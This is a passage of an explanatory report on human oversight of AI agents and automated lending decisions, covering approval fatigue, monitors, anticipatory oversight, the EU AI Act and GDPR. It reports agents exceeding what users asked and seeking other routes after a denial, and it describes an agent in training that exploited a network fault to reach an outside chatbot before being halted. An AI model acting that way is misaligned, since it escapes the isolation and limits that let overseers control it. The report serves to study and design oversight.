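
### Asking less often

One answer is to require approval only for irreversible or high-impact actions, as Singapore's framework does with its checkpoints. If 40 of the bank agent's 2,000 daily calls needed approval, an officer could spend five minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes.

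The bank would have to choose the right 40. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. In that simulation, asking less often helped only when the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered. A list based on payment size would miss the email to the insurance broker, which involves no payment. The officer would also need to see where the attached information came from, since the email alone might look harmless.

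Engineers can also reduce the number of prompts with a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. The same reduction would leave the loan officer with 320 calls, or 2 hours and 40 minutes of review at 30 seconds each.

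This works only if engineers have configured the sandbox correctly. It also suits programming better than lending, because a loan agent has to contact employers and applicants. Even inside the sandbox, an agent may do more than the user asked, as several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had experienced.

Another option is to hold one action for review while independent ones continue, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The agent could prepare a refusal, leave it for the officer and keep collecting documents for other applicants. The officer would then be under less pressure to approve quickly, because the other work would not be waiting. If unanswered requests also expire, as in Besanson's SARC system, nobody can approve an action by ignoring it.

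The difficulty is deciding which actions are independent. If the officer doubts the refusal because the applicant's employer has not replied, other applications can go ahead. If the officer suspects that the agent is misreading payslips, the officer needs to hold the letters for every application that contains one. When a user denies a request, agents tend to look for another way to reach their goal, so the denial may also need to cover more than one command.

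### Reviewing afterwards and watching automatically

An officer can review finished sequences without delaying the agent, but the chance of finding a fault depends heavily on how the officer samples them. Reading 100 randomly chosen calls takes 50 minutes and gives only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including all three steps that sent the hospital details to the broker. Reading five complete applications takes the same time and gives a 5% chance of seeing the whole sequence. Both methods would miss a single case on most days. Reading complete applications could reveal a recurring fault within weeks, but it could not undo the disclosures that had already occurred.

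An automated monitor can check everything and alert a person when something seems wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

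The rule favours a pause when staff are uncertain, but staff have to pause the activity themselves, so it could continue if nobody responded. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

False alarms can also bring back the problem of fatigue. Suppose two of the loan agent's 2,000 daily calls are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 22 alerts a day, about two of them genuine. An officer has time to investigate 22 alerts, but may stop doing so carefully after a month in which about 600 were false. The officer also won't learn of the harmful calls the monitor misses unless someone reviews some of the unflagged calls.

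### Writing the limits in advance

In anticipatory oversight, people set limits before an agent acts and revise them from experience, so they do not need to keep up with it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a full philosophical account of this approach. Its example is a "Secretary Agent" that manages email for the head of a research group. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and passing on whatever needs her attention. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every action, but if she looked only at overall figures, she might never learn that it had mentioned unpublished results to a journalist.

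She therefore begins by writing a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions. She might forbid the agent from discussing unpublished work, tell it that collaborators' trust matters more than a quick reply, and require it to refer every journalist to her. Software could enforce the last rule by checking the sender against a list, but it could not reliably test whether a reply preserves someone's trust, so the agent has to interpret that part of the agenda.

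The process then runs in a cycle:

- **Specification:** she sets the task and the agenda.
- **Running:** the agent plans and acts within the agenda, and hands over to her when it meets an escalation condition.
- **Inspection:** she reviews the logs and the agent's justifications for its choices, then revises the agenda for the next round.

If inspection showed that the agent had turned away a distressed student because it classed student meetings as low priority, she could add an escalation condition.

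The cycle adapts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older theory of how people supervise automated machinery. A supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest step to sustain and the one a fast agent disrupts most, so Baum and colleagues move most of the supervisor's effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

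Managers already delegate to people in much this way. But an employee picks up an organisation's unwritten expectations, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. The head of the group can't count on either with an AI agent, so she has to spell out plans and values that she could leave unspoken with a human secretary. Baum and colleagues call these "distal" reasons because they are remote from any single action, unlike "proximal" reasons, such as whether to send a particular draft now. An agent could answer every message promptly and politely and still damage the group's reputation over a month.

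When something goes wrong, the head of the group owes the people affected an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. They also distinguish four kinds of failure, which point to different people as responsible. For example, she may have left out an important rule (specification), the software may have turned a sound rule into a poor instruction (translation), the agent may have disobeyed (compliance), or she may have overlooked the problem in the logs (inspection). These distinctions make it harder for a developer to blame her for an agent that ignored a clear prohibition.

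### Does oversight collapse into constraint enforcement?

There is a strong case that anticipatory oversight is ordinary design under a more reassuring name. While the agent answers 300 emails, software applies the agenda, and the person who wrote it may be asleep. The bank's €50,000 cap also applies a decision that people made earlier, yet it is a technical constraint. Escalation conditions don't obviously change this, since they are also limits that someone wrote in advance. They bring a person in for situations the author foresaw, but human judgement is most valuable in situations nobody foresaw.

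Oversight depends on what people keep doing after they write the limits. Two banks could start with the same agent and the same rules. At one, an officer reads complete cases every evening and can change the rules or stop the agent. At the other, the person who wrote the rules has left and nobody reads the logs. On the first day, the agents will behave alike and an auditor comparing the banks' software would find no difference, even though only the first bank has human oversight. After a month, the first bank may have noticed that its agent was sending hospital details to an insurance broker and put a stop to this, while the second bank's agent will still be sending them.

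I find the reply convincing, but it makes demanding conditions.

Inspection has to happen often enough to catch a fault before it does much damage. At 100 applications a day, a bad rule can affect at most 100 applicants before someone can correct it if reviews happen every evening, but about 3,000 if they happen monthly. The inspector can also become as careless as a tired approver, which is one way to create the illusion of control that Baum and colleagues discuss as an objection to their own proposal.

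The objection still largely holds when the harm is irreversible. The improved rule doesn't help the first applicant whose medical history reaches an insurer. Either a person has to decide before such an action takes effect, or the bank has to prevent the agent from taking it. Baum and colleagues accept that anticipatory oversight has to work alongside intervention while the agent is running, and they use the agenda to specify when people should step in.

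#### The test of Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its task. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that recruit staff or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but not coding agents in general. Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from people using coding agents, which Article 14 generally does not cover.

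The sceptic is right that if a bank only wrote limits before launch, nobody would oversee the agent during use. But the agent is in use for months or years, so an officer's evening inspection takes place during use. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to watch each action. Baum and colleagues consider their approach arguably in line with the article for similar reasons.

The five abilities in Article 14(4) are a stricter test. An officer can use good logs to look for anomalies and interpret outputs. To stop the agent, the officer needs a control that works while it is running, and someone has to be available to use it overnight. Being able to override or reverse an output is little help after an email has been sent, so the officer must be able to intervene before irreversible actions like this. Written limits alone could not meet the requirement, but anticipatory oversight could if the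 bank combined it with regular inspection, a working stop control and approval gates for irreversible steps.

This reading is not settled law. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Office, the European Commission's centre of expertise on AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Such drift would also undermine the inspection cycle, because last month's logs would be a poor guide to whether this month's limits were adequate.

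### OpenAI's halt system and reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines automatic limits with human decisions. It divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, training involves many actions that no one reviews individually, so OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without internet access. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and automatically stops the job.

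People can also stop a job through Control Room, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*. Control Room marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests from the jobs that Control Room covers. These include all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

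The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or a monitor with the power to pause jobs, decides to stop the job. That decision can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the company stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. An agent making 2,000 calls spread evenly over 24 hours would make about one call in 35 seconds and more than 200 in 2.5 hours. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, which OpenAI is working on, would therefore make little difference in a case like this.

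The reviews operate on a much longer timescale. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The eventual aim is to produce safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

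In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a member of another team to write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond to it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can then each veto the training run. The guidelines also call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, whereas the August rule relied on staff to pause it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

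| Part of the arrangement | What software applies | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation during research | Blocks internet access and stops a job that gets through | How strict the isolation should be |
| Monitoring | Flags suspicious activity and pages staff | Whether the alarm is genuine and how serious it is |
| Control Room | Refuses further output after a halt order or a system failure | Whether to give the order, unless a monitor has already done so |
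| Priority alerts | Pauses training if nobody acknowledges an alert in time | What the alert means and whether training can continue |
| Safety case | Supplies test results and logs as evidence | Whether the evidence is good enough, or a veto is justified |
| Review before wider use | Supplies evaluation results | Whether the model and its safeguards are ready for the next stage |

Technical constraints account for most of what happens within the first minute, and people exercise most of their judgement before a run or after an alarm. This division makes sense for systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, and the inspection cycle continues as long as the company uses incidents to revise its limits. The company did so after the September incident, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

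Under the rule on priority alerts, training pauses automatically if all the staff on duty are asleep. The constraint does not ensure that anyone investigates the alert, because training continues if one of them acknowledges it without investigating.

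## How can an organisation meet both duties?

Suppose a lender's software makes 400 recommendations a day on consumer loans. The lender needs limits that apply to every application and people who can correct the software when it is wrong, but it has only so many staff. It can divide the work in six steps:

1. List the harms the system could cause.
2. Remove or limit by design whatever it can.
3. Assign each remaining requirement to a technical constraint, a human decision or a later audit.
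4. Name an owner for each requirement.
5. Give overseers the information, time and training they need, and the power to stop the system.
6. Use overrides and complaints to revise both the rules and the risk assessment.

No single law prescribes this order, but Article 9 of the AI Act also puts design ahead of other controls. Following it keeps reviewers from spending time on mistakes that a better application form would have prevented.

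### Sorting the requirements

The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises organisations to begin by mapping their decisions and identifying where a system only advises and where it effectively decides. If a lender's software labels every output a "recommendation" but staff accept nearly all of them, the lender should list the harms as though the software made the decisions.

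Those harms include loans that the lender should have refused because the borrower can't repay them, so a list that covers only wrongful refusals is incomplete. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness.

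The lender can prevent some harms through the system's design. Article 18 bars it from using special category data, such as health data, in the assessment, and from using social networks as an outside source. If engineers leave out those fields and connections, reviewers don't have to check each file for breaches. The lender can also choose a simpler model, such as a decision tree. The EDPS TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that people often have no natural baseline for judging a credit score. A decision tree gives them more to check because it reaches each result through a series of visible tests.

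The ban on health data complicates the case of the applicant who missed four payments while in hospital. The lender can't ask about the illness, but an officer can still rely on the employer's letter and the cleared arrears. It is less clear whether the officer may consider medical details that the applicant volunteers on appeal, so the lender should settle this with its lawyers before it designs the appeal form.

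The lender then assigns what is left:

| Requirement | Main control | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Lend no more than €50,000 | Technical constraint: a hard cap | Reviewing the cap against losses |
| Use no health or social network data | Technical constraint: no such fields or connections | Checking uploaded documents for health details |
| Catch misread incomes | Technical constraint: hold any improbable figure | Comparing the figure with the payslip |
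| Treat cleared arrears fairly | Human decision | Reading the file and any letters |
| Hear applicants who object | Human decision | Listening, and deciding again |
| Avoid discrimination between groups | Later audit of many decisions | Interpreting the figures and changing the model |

The first three rules are precise and concern facts that the software can observe, so they meet two of Koch's criteria for a good runtime rule. An audit is suited to finding discrimination because the pattern appears only across many decisions, but the audit comes too late for the applicants whose decisions it examines. Those applicants still need a way to object, so the last two rows depend on each other.

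### Naming an owner

An owner is the person who has to act when a control fails. A department is a poor owner because everyone in it can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a useful model, although the code is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. It separates four responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, providing assurance, and overseeing the whole. At the lender, the head of consumer lending might own the risk of wrongful refusals. A modelling team could monitor the figures, internal auditors could check them independently, and a board committee could supervise all three. "Risk oversight" here means supervising how the company manages risk, not supervising a running AI system.

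The code also expects companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the head of consumer lending is responsible for wrongful refusals but can't hire another reviewer, the lender hasn't given them the means to do the job.

### How many reviewers?

At 10 minutes each, the 400 recommendations take about 67 hours to review. If a reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the lender needs 12 reviewers. If the software refers only 15% of cases, the 60 files take 10 hours to review and two people are enough, but the other 340 decisions go out without individual review.

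The lender's two reviewers would do better to study 60 files properly than to glance at all 400. Reviewing everything would leave them 108 seconds per file, and the decisions might still count as solely automated. The Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's own inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Few people could do that in 108 seconds. The EDPS also advises organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

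#### What the choice changes in law

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if 12 reviewers really decide all 400 applications. If the software decides 340 of them, the lender probably needs one of the article's exceptions for those decisions and has to offer human intervention on request.

The Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so the right covers all 400 applicants, including those whose files a reviewer has already read. The lender would therefore still need an appeals process if it hired 12 reviewers. When it refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant without delay, disclose the automated processing, and explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

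A lender also has to check its national law, because a directive takes effect mainly through the legislation each member state adopts. In October 2026 the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its consumer credit rules (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos*, 2026).

Adding human reviewers does not change whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, at least on the Commission's current reading. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) finds no exemption in the draft guidelines for systems with a human in the loop. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants, which stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire.

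#### What the choice changes in the design

The 340 unreviewed decisions also create work. Suppose 80 of them are refusals, a quarter of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. That adds 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If the lender also audits 10% of the 340, at 10 minutes each, it needs another 5 hours and 40 minutes. The total is now 22 hours and 20 minutes, which takes four reviewers. This is still far fewer than 12, but if the lender budgeted for only two, they would have no time for audits and very little for appeals.

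The lender also has to choose which 60 files to refer. The referral rules should cover files where the software's confidence is low, but its confidence may be quite high for an applicant who missed four payments. The rules should therefore also include other signs, such as arrears that the applicant has since cleared or income from an unusual source. The audit should sample the remaining files partly at random, because targeted rules catch only the problems that somebody expected.

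Alternatively, the lender could refer every recommended refusal to a reviewer. If the software recommends refusing 120 applicants a day, reading those files takes 20 hours and again needs four reviewers. Nobody would then be refused a loan without a person reading their file. The unread files would all be approvals, so the lender would have to use its audits to look for loans that borrowers can't afford, which would take more staff time.

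### What the reviewers need

Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Someone with the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and fitting intentions make it likely that they will try. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) contains practical measures that support each condition. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a formal compliance test, but a lender could adopt most of it.

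#### Power to intervene

Some overseers need more causal power than others. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem to the provider.

The EDPS recommends override controls that are easy to reach and a job description that expressly allows their use. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, a term from manufacturing, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the whole system without risking reprisal. Protecting operators who intervene is as important as giving them the controls. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

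Overseers who have no real choice may also stop seeing the outcome as theirs. In an experiment with a simulated drone task, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

#### Access to relevant information

A reviewer with epistemic access knows enough to recognise a risk and act on it, but need not understand every detail of the model. They do need to see the system's input, and Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but not its input. A reviewer who sees only a low score and a list of reasons might never discover that the software had confused an annual salary with a monthly one.

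The EDPS recommends plain-language reasons for each decision, confidence scores, and training that covers known failures. It also wants the screen to hide sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need.

An independent second review can supply knowledge the first reviewer lacked. The EDPS describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the parallel version, both decide without seeing each other's view, which avoids anchoring the second reviewer but requires both to do the whole assessment.

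The checklist calls for more than one reviewer on decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. A strict reading would apply this to most of the lender's decisions and double the cost of review. A more realistic plan might reserve parallel review for the 10 most difficult or disputed files a day. This would add 1 hour and 40 minutes of work a day and bring the daily total to 24 hours, the full capacity of four reviewers. The lender would then need a fifth reviewer to cover holidays and illness.

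#### Agency

Sterz and colleagues' third condition is self-control, which means the overseer must be able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who is exhausted lacks self-control in this sense, as does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS restates the condition as "agency" and stresses the ability to override the system when appropriate. The two versions call for somewhat different remedies, because a reviewer can be afraid to disagree without being too tired to notice problems, or the reverse.

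To keep reviewers attentive, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, rotation between tasks, and breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each file and reviews for six hours a day, the lender's daily quota would be 36 files. A manager who raises it to 50 cuts the time for each file to about seven minutes, and should have to justify that to the person responsible for the risk of wrongful refusals.

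The EDPS recommends a formal escalation route to protect reviewers' freedom to disagree. The route covers disagreements between two reviewers and between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. It includes a documented way to break ties and access to senior management if necessary. A reviewer who doubts a refusal can then escalate it instead of accepting the score or overruling it alone.

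#### Fitting intentions

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone involved. The most likely problem at a lender is a conflict of roles. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of loans issued has a reason to approve unaffordable ones, and one whose manager measures only speed has a reason to accept whatever the software recommends.

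Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if they expect to have trouble explaining themselves. The lender can avoid this by requiring the same short explanation whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation.

No measure guarantees that overseers will have good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. An organisation might, for example, tell the reviewers what happened to the applicants whose refusals they reversed.

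### The Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, takes a stricter view of how much people should review. Its guide to Article 14 of the AI Act, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

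AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, with a person validating each action even when there are many. It defines a human on the loop more narrowly than Baum and Laux do, as someone who can reverse an action after the system has taken it. It does not particularly recommend this approach because it is concerned that some effects on people's rights are hard to undo.

In one of the guide's two examples, a doctor confirms or adjusts each insulin dose that a system proposes. In the other, which is closer to lending, a system suggests an amount of social aid for each family, and an official then decides each case individually. AESIA favours individual review for social aid because the decision greatly affects the family and doesn't have to be immediate.

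On this advice, the lender should hire 12 reviewers. The lender could reply that a refused loan is easier to correct than a wrong dose of insulin, and that the EDPS accepts oversight in proportion to the risk. This argument is reasonable for a small personal loan, but weaker if the applicant needs the money by Friday to keep a flat, because a successful appeal next month won't get the flat back. So the lender could refer urgent applications to a person. AESIA also holds that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its checks and governance should be, so a lender that reviews 15% of cases should expect to spend some of the savings on testing and audits.

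AESIA's guide explains in more detail than the EDPS guide what the provider and the deployer should each document, in a list of 32 items. AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision, so that anyone can later see where they differed. But its guide has little on workloads or on protecting staff who disagree, which the EDPS guide covers well.

AESIA also requires a way to switch off the system immediately, whichever level of review the deployer chooses, and refers to a business continuity plan for restoring the service. If a reviewer at the lender stops the software, each day four people with 24 hours between them can decide 144 applications by hand, and another 256 join the queue. Without a plan for that queue, managers will be under pressure to restart the software before anyone has found the fault.

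### Learning from overrides and complaints

Suppose that in one month the reviewers reverse 25 refusals because the software misread a salary, and 12 because the applicant had cleared old arrears. The lender can fix the misreadings with a better form or a stricter check on improbable incomes. The other 12 reversals may justify a new rule that gives less weight to arrears once the applicant has paid them. Some applicants with unusual reasons for missing payments will still need a human reviewer, but the reviewers will see fewer routine cases.

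Complaints provide information about the 340 decisions that nobody reviewed. If many appeals succeed for the same reason, the referral rules are missing a type of case. DLA Piper advises organisations to respond to repeated successful appeals by repairing the process as well as correcting the individual results. The lender should also revisit its risk assessment, because it may have accepted the residual risk on the assumption that such errors were rare.

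Complaints are a biased sample, however. Someone with an unaffordable loan has little reason to complain on the day they receive it, so the lender also has to look at later arrears. Overrides can also be wrong. The EDPS suggests using feedback to retrain the model or update the system, but a lender that did this without checking the overrides might build its reviewers' prejudices into the software.

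The lender should also revisit the oversight whenever the software changes. As the EDPS warns, an update can make the reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

#### When people have to intervene too often

Frequent corrections may show that the software isn't ready. The EDPS warns that a system has a deficient design if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that the organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production.

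IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the danger. According to the EDPS, some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. But many doctors didn't have time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so. The EDPS adds that confidence in human checks can lead an organisation to neglect testing.

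A system can refer cases to people without needing them to correct its decisions. The lender planned to refer 60 difficult files a day, and if reviewers agree with the software on 54 of them, the arrangement may be working well. If they reverse 40, or the audit finds that one in ten of the unreviewed decisions was wrong, the four reviewers are making up for a poor system. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent", so the lender should set one before launch, when it has less to lose by admitting that the software has failed. It could then have people decide every application during a trial period and reduce human review only if the error rate is low enough.

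#### When a filter works well

The opposite mistake is to cut human review generally because a technical constraint works. Suppose the lender installs a filter for forged payslips, its fraud losses fall by 90%, and a manager proposes keeping one reviewer out of four.

The result justifies cutting only the time reviewers spent looking for forged payslips. The filter doesn't help people with cleared arrears or borrowers who can't afford their loans, and the duty to hear applicants who object remains the same. The forgeries that still get through are the ones the filter can't recognise, and reviewers may have become less alert to them. Sterz and colleagues refer to "learned carelessness", which can develop when an automated system has worked without trouble for some time.

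The lender should therefore identify which requirement on its list the filter serves. It can reduce review for that requirement after auditing a sample of the applications that passed the filter. If this frees two hours a day, the appeals desk would probably benefit from the extra time.

### Dividing the work with the provider

If the lender buys its software, the two companies have to divide these tasks:

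| Task | Software company (provider) | Lender (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of review | Build in ways to hold or release a recommendation | Choose which cases a person decides |
| Information | Show inputs, reasons and known weaknesses | Train reviewers and give them the rest of the file |
| Intervention | Supply working override and stop controls | Authorise staff to use them and plan for the backlog |
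| Records | Log the recommendation and the final decision | Analyse the differences and the reasons |
| Updates | Explain what has changed | Retrain reviewers and revise the risk assessment |

DLA Piper points out that the deployer controls many of the conditions that decide whether oversight works, including reviewers' time, training and productivity targets. A lender can't buy these with the software, but it can use the contract to ensure it can reconstruct a decision, record overrides with the reasons, and learn of updates before they take effect. The lender should also know who can pause the system and how quickly.

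Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, including those that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, internal governance and complaint arrangements. The six steps above produce most of that material.

A lender can also become a provider without intending to. Data Protection Report lists three ways: creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, putting the organisation's name on another company's high-risk system, and substantially modifying such a system. A lender that builds a credit-assessment agent on a general-purpose model would therefore have to perform the tasks in both columns.

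### What a small lender can do

A small lender may find full review easier than a large one does. At 10 minutes each, 30 recommendations take five hours, which one person can manage in a day. Two part-time reviewers would be better, because they could cover for each other and give a second opinion on difficult files. Full review may well cost less than designing and auditing referral rules. If the reviewers really make the decisions, it also keeps those decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

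Few small lenders could adopt every measure in the EDPS checklist, which includes independent outside audits, regular reports to management and simulated faults. The EDPS accepts lighter approaches for lower-risk processing, but a wrongful refusal is just as serious for the applicant when the lender is small. A small lender could keep the measures that cost little, such as a daily quota, written permission to override or stop the software, a log of overrides, and a named person who hears appeals. It can also combine some jobs, for example by having the manager who owns a risk monitor it, as long as somebody else, perhaps an outside accountant, occasionally checks a sample of files.

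It should also buy software that its staff can understand. A plain scorecard with a working override may suit two part-time reviewers better than a slightly more accurate model whose outputs neither of them can explain.

AESIA notes that small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may provide the AI Act's technical documentation using a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. This reduces paperwork for a small provider, but a small lender using the system must still assign competent people to oversee it.

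## How can anyone tell whether the oversight is real?

An auditor can check the bank's €50,000 cap in an afternoon by submitting test applications for €49,999, €50,000 and €50,001 and searching the payment records for any loan above the cap. The written rule gives the right answer in every case, so two competent auditors should reach the same verdict. They would know whether the cap works, though not whether €50,000 is a sensible figure.

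The loan officer leaves weaker evidence because, as with any approval gate, the log doesn't show how carefully they considered the file. A very short review time is a warning sign, but a long one proves little, since the officer may have spent it on other work. To find out whether officers exercise judgement, somebody has to test them on cases with known answers and compare the results with appeals, second opinions and the officers' own reports.

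### Checklists and tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. One is for an auditor to use a checklist based on the article, checking whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

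Checklists take little effort and reliably reveal a missing stop button, but a company can tick every item while its overseers catch nothing. In the Polish job centres, an auditor could have ticked "staff can change the profile", although staff changed about one in 170 profiles. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist could also keep growing to include particular skills or a maximum shift length, and the EDPS checklist already covers some of this. No one has settled how often to repeat the check.

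The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups of loan officers different explanations of the same score. Such tests measure what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but they need people trained in experimental methods, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. A result from a hospital may not hold in a bank, and a software update or a change of staff may make last year's result out of date.

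Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first, then an empirical test where the result is unclear. That would save money, but it could miss the most worrying organisations, which are the ones that pass the checklist easily. Signs of trouble in the records, such as a run of successful appeals, would be a better trigger for a full test.

Harmonised standards might eventually settle some of these questions. Langer and colleagues warn that until concrete standards exist, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always argue in hindsight that its own was the best possible. This uncertainty may also discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

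### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say they believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Checking compliance is an unusual problem for a regulator because awareness is a state of mind.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than warn overseers about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing doesn't achieve that. They also think deployers share the duty, since deployers control workload and other working conditions that contribute to the bias. If this reading is right, evidence that overseers were biased could help show a breach, which can lead to a substantial fine.

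That evidence is hard to get. An officer who confirms a wrongful refusal may have trusted the software too much, misread the payslip or made a judgement that happened to be wrong. It is rarely possible to tell which from a single decision, and psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions. A court could order a re-enactment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too expensive in most cases.

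A standard psychological test for automation bias might one day be a cheaper way to check oversight. The nearest existing example is the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice, but psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behavior. A test of associations also might not detect automation bias, which is mainly a failure of attention.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical route for now. A psychologist could examine what the bank told its officers about automation bias, how many files they had to handle, and whether the time stamps suggest lapses of attention. Such testimony can show that the conditions made the bias likely, but not that it caused a particular refusal.

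It is even harder to tell whether oversight is real when nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but the overseer lets the list stand.

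That could be automation bias, or the overseer may have considered the list and decided that a difference of one person in such a small group doesn't indicate unfairness. The provider's 80% figure doesn't bind the overseer, who has to consider EU discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics. An expert could establish that the overseer spent 20 seconds on the list but couldn't establish that the list was wrong.

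### Hits and false alarms

Where there is a right answer, auditors can borrow a method from psychology. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of an AI system as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong among many cases where nothing is. Two figures describe how well the person does:

- The **hit rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides.
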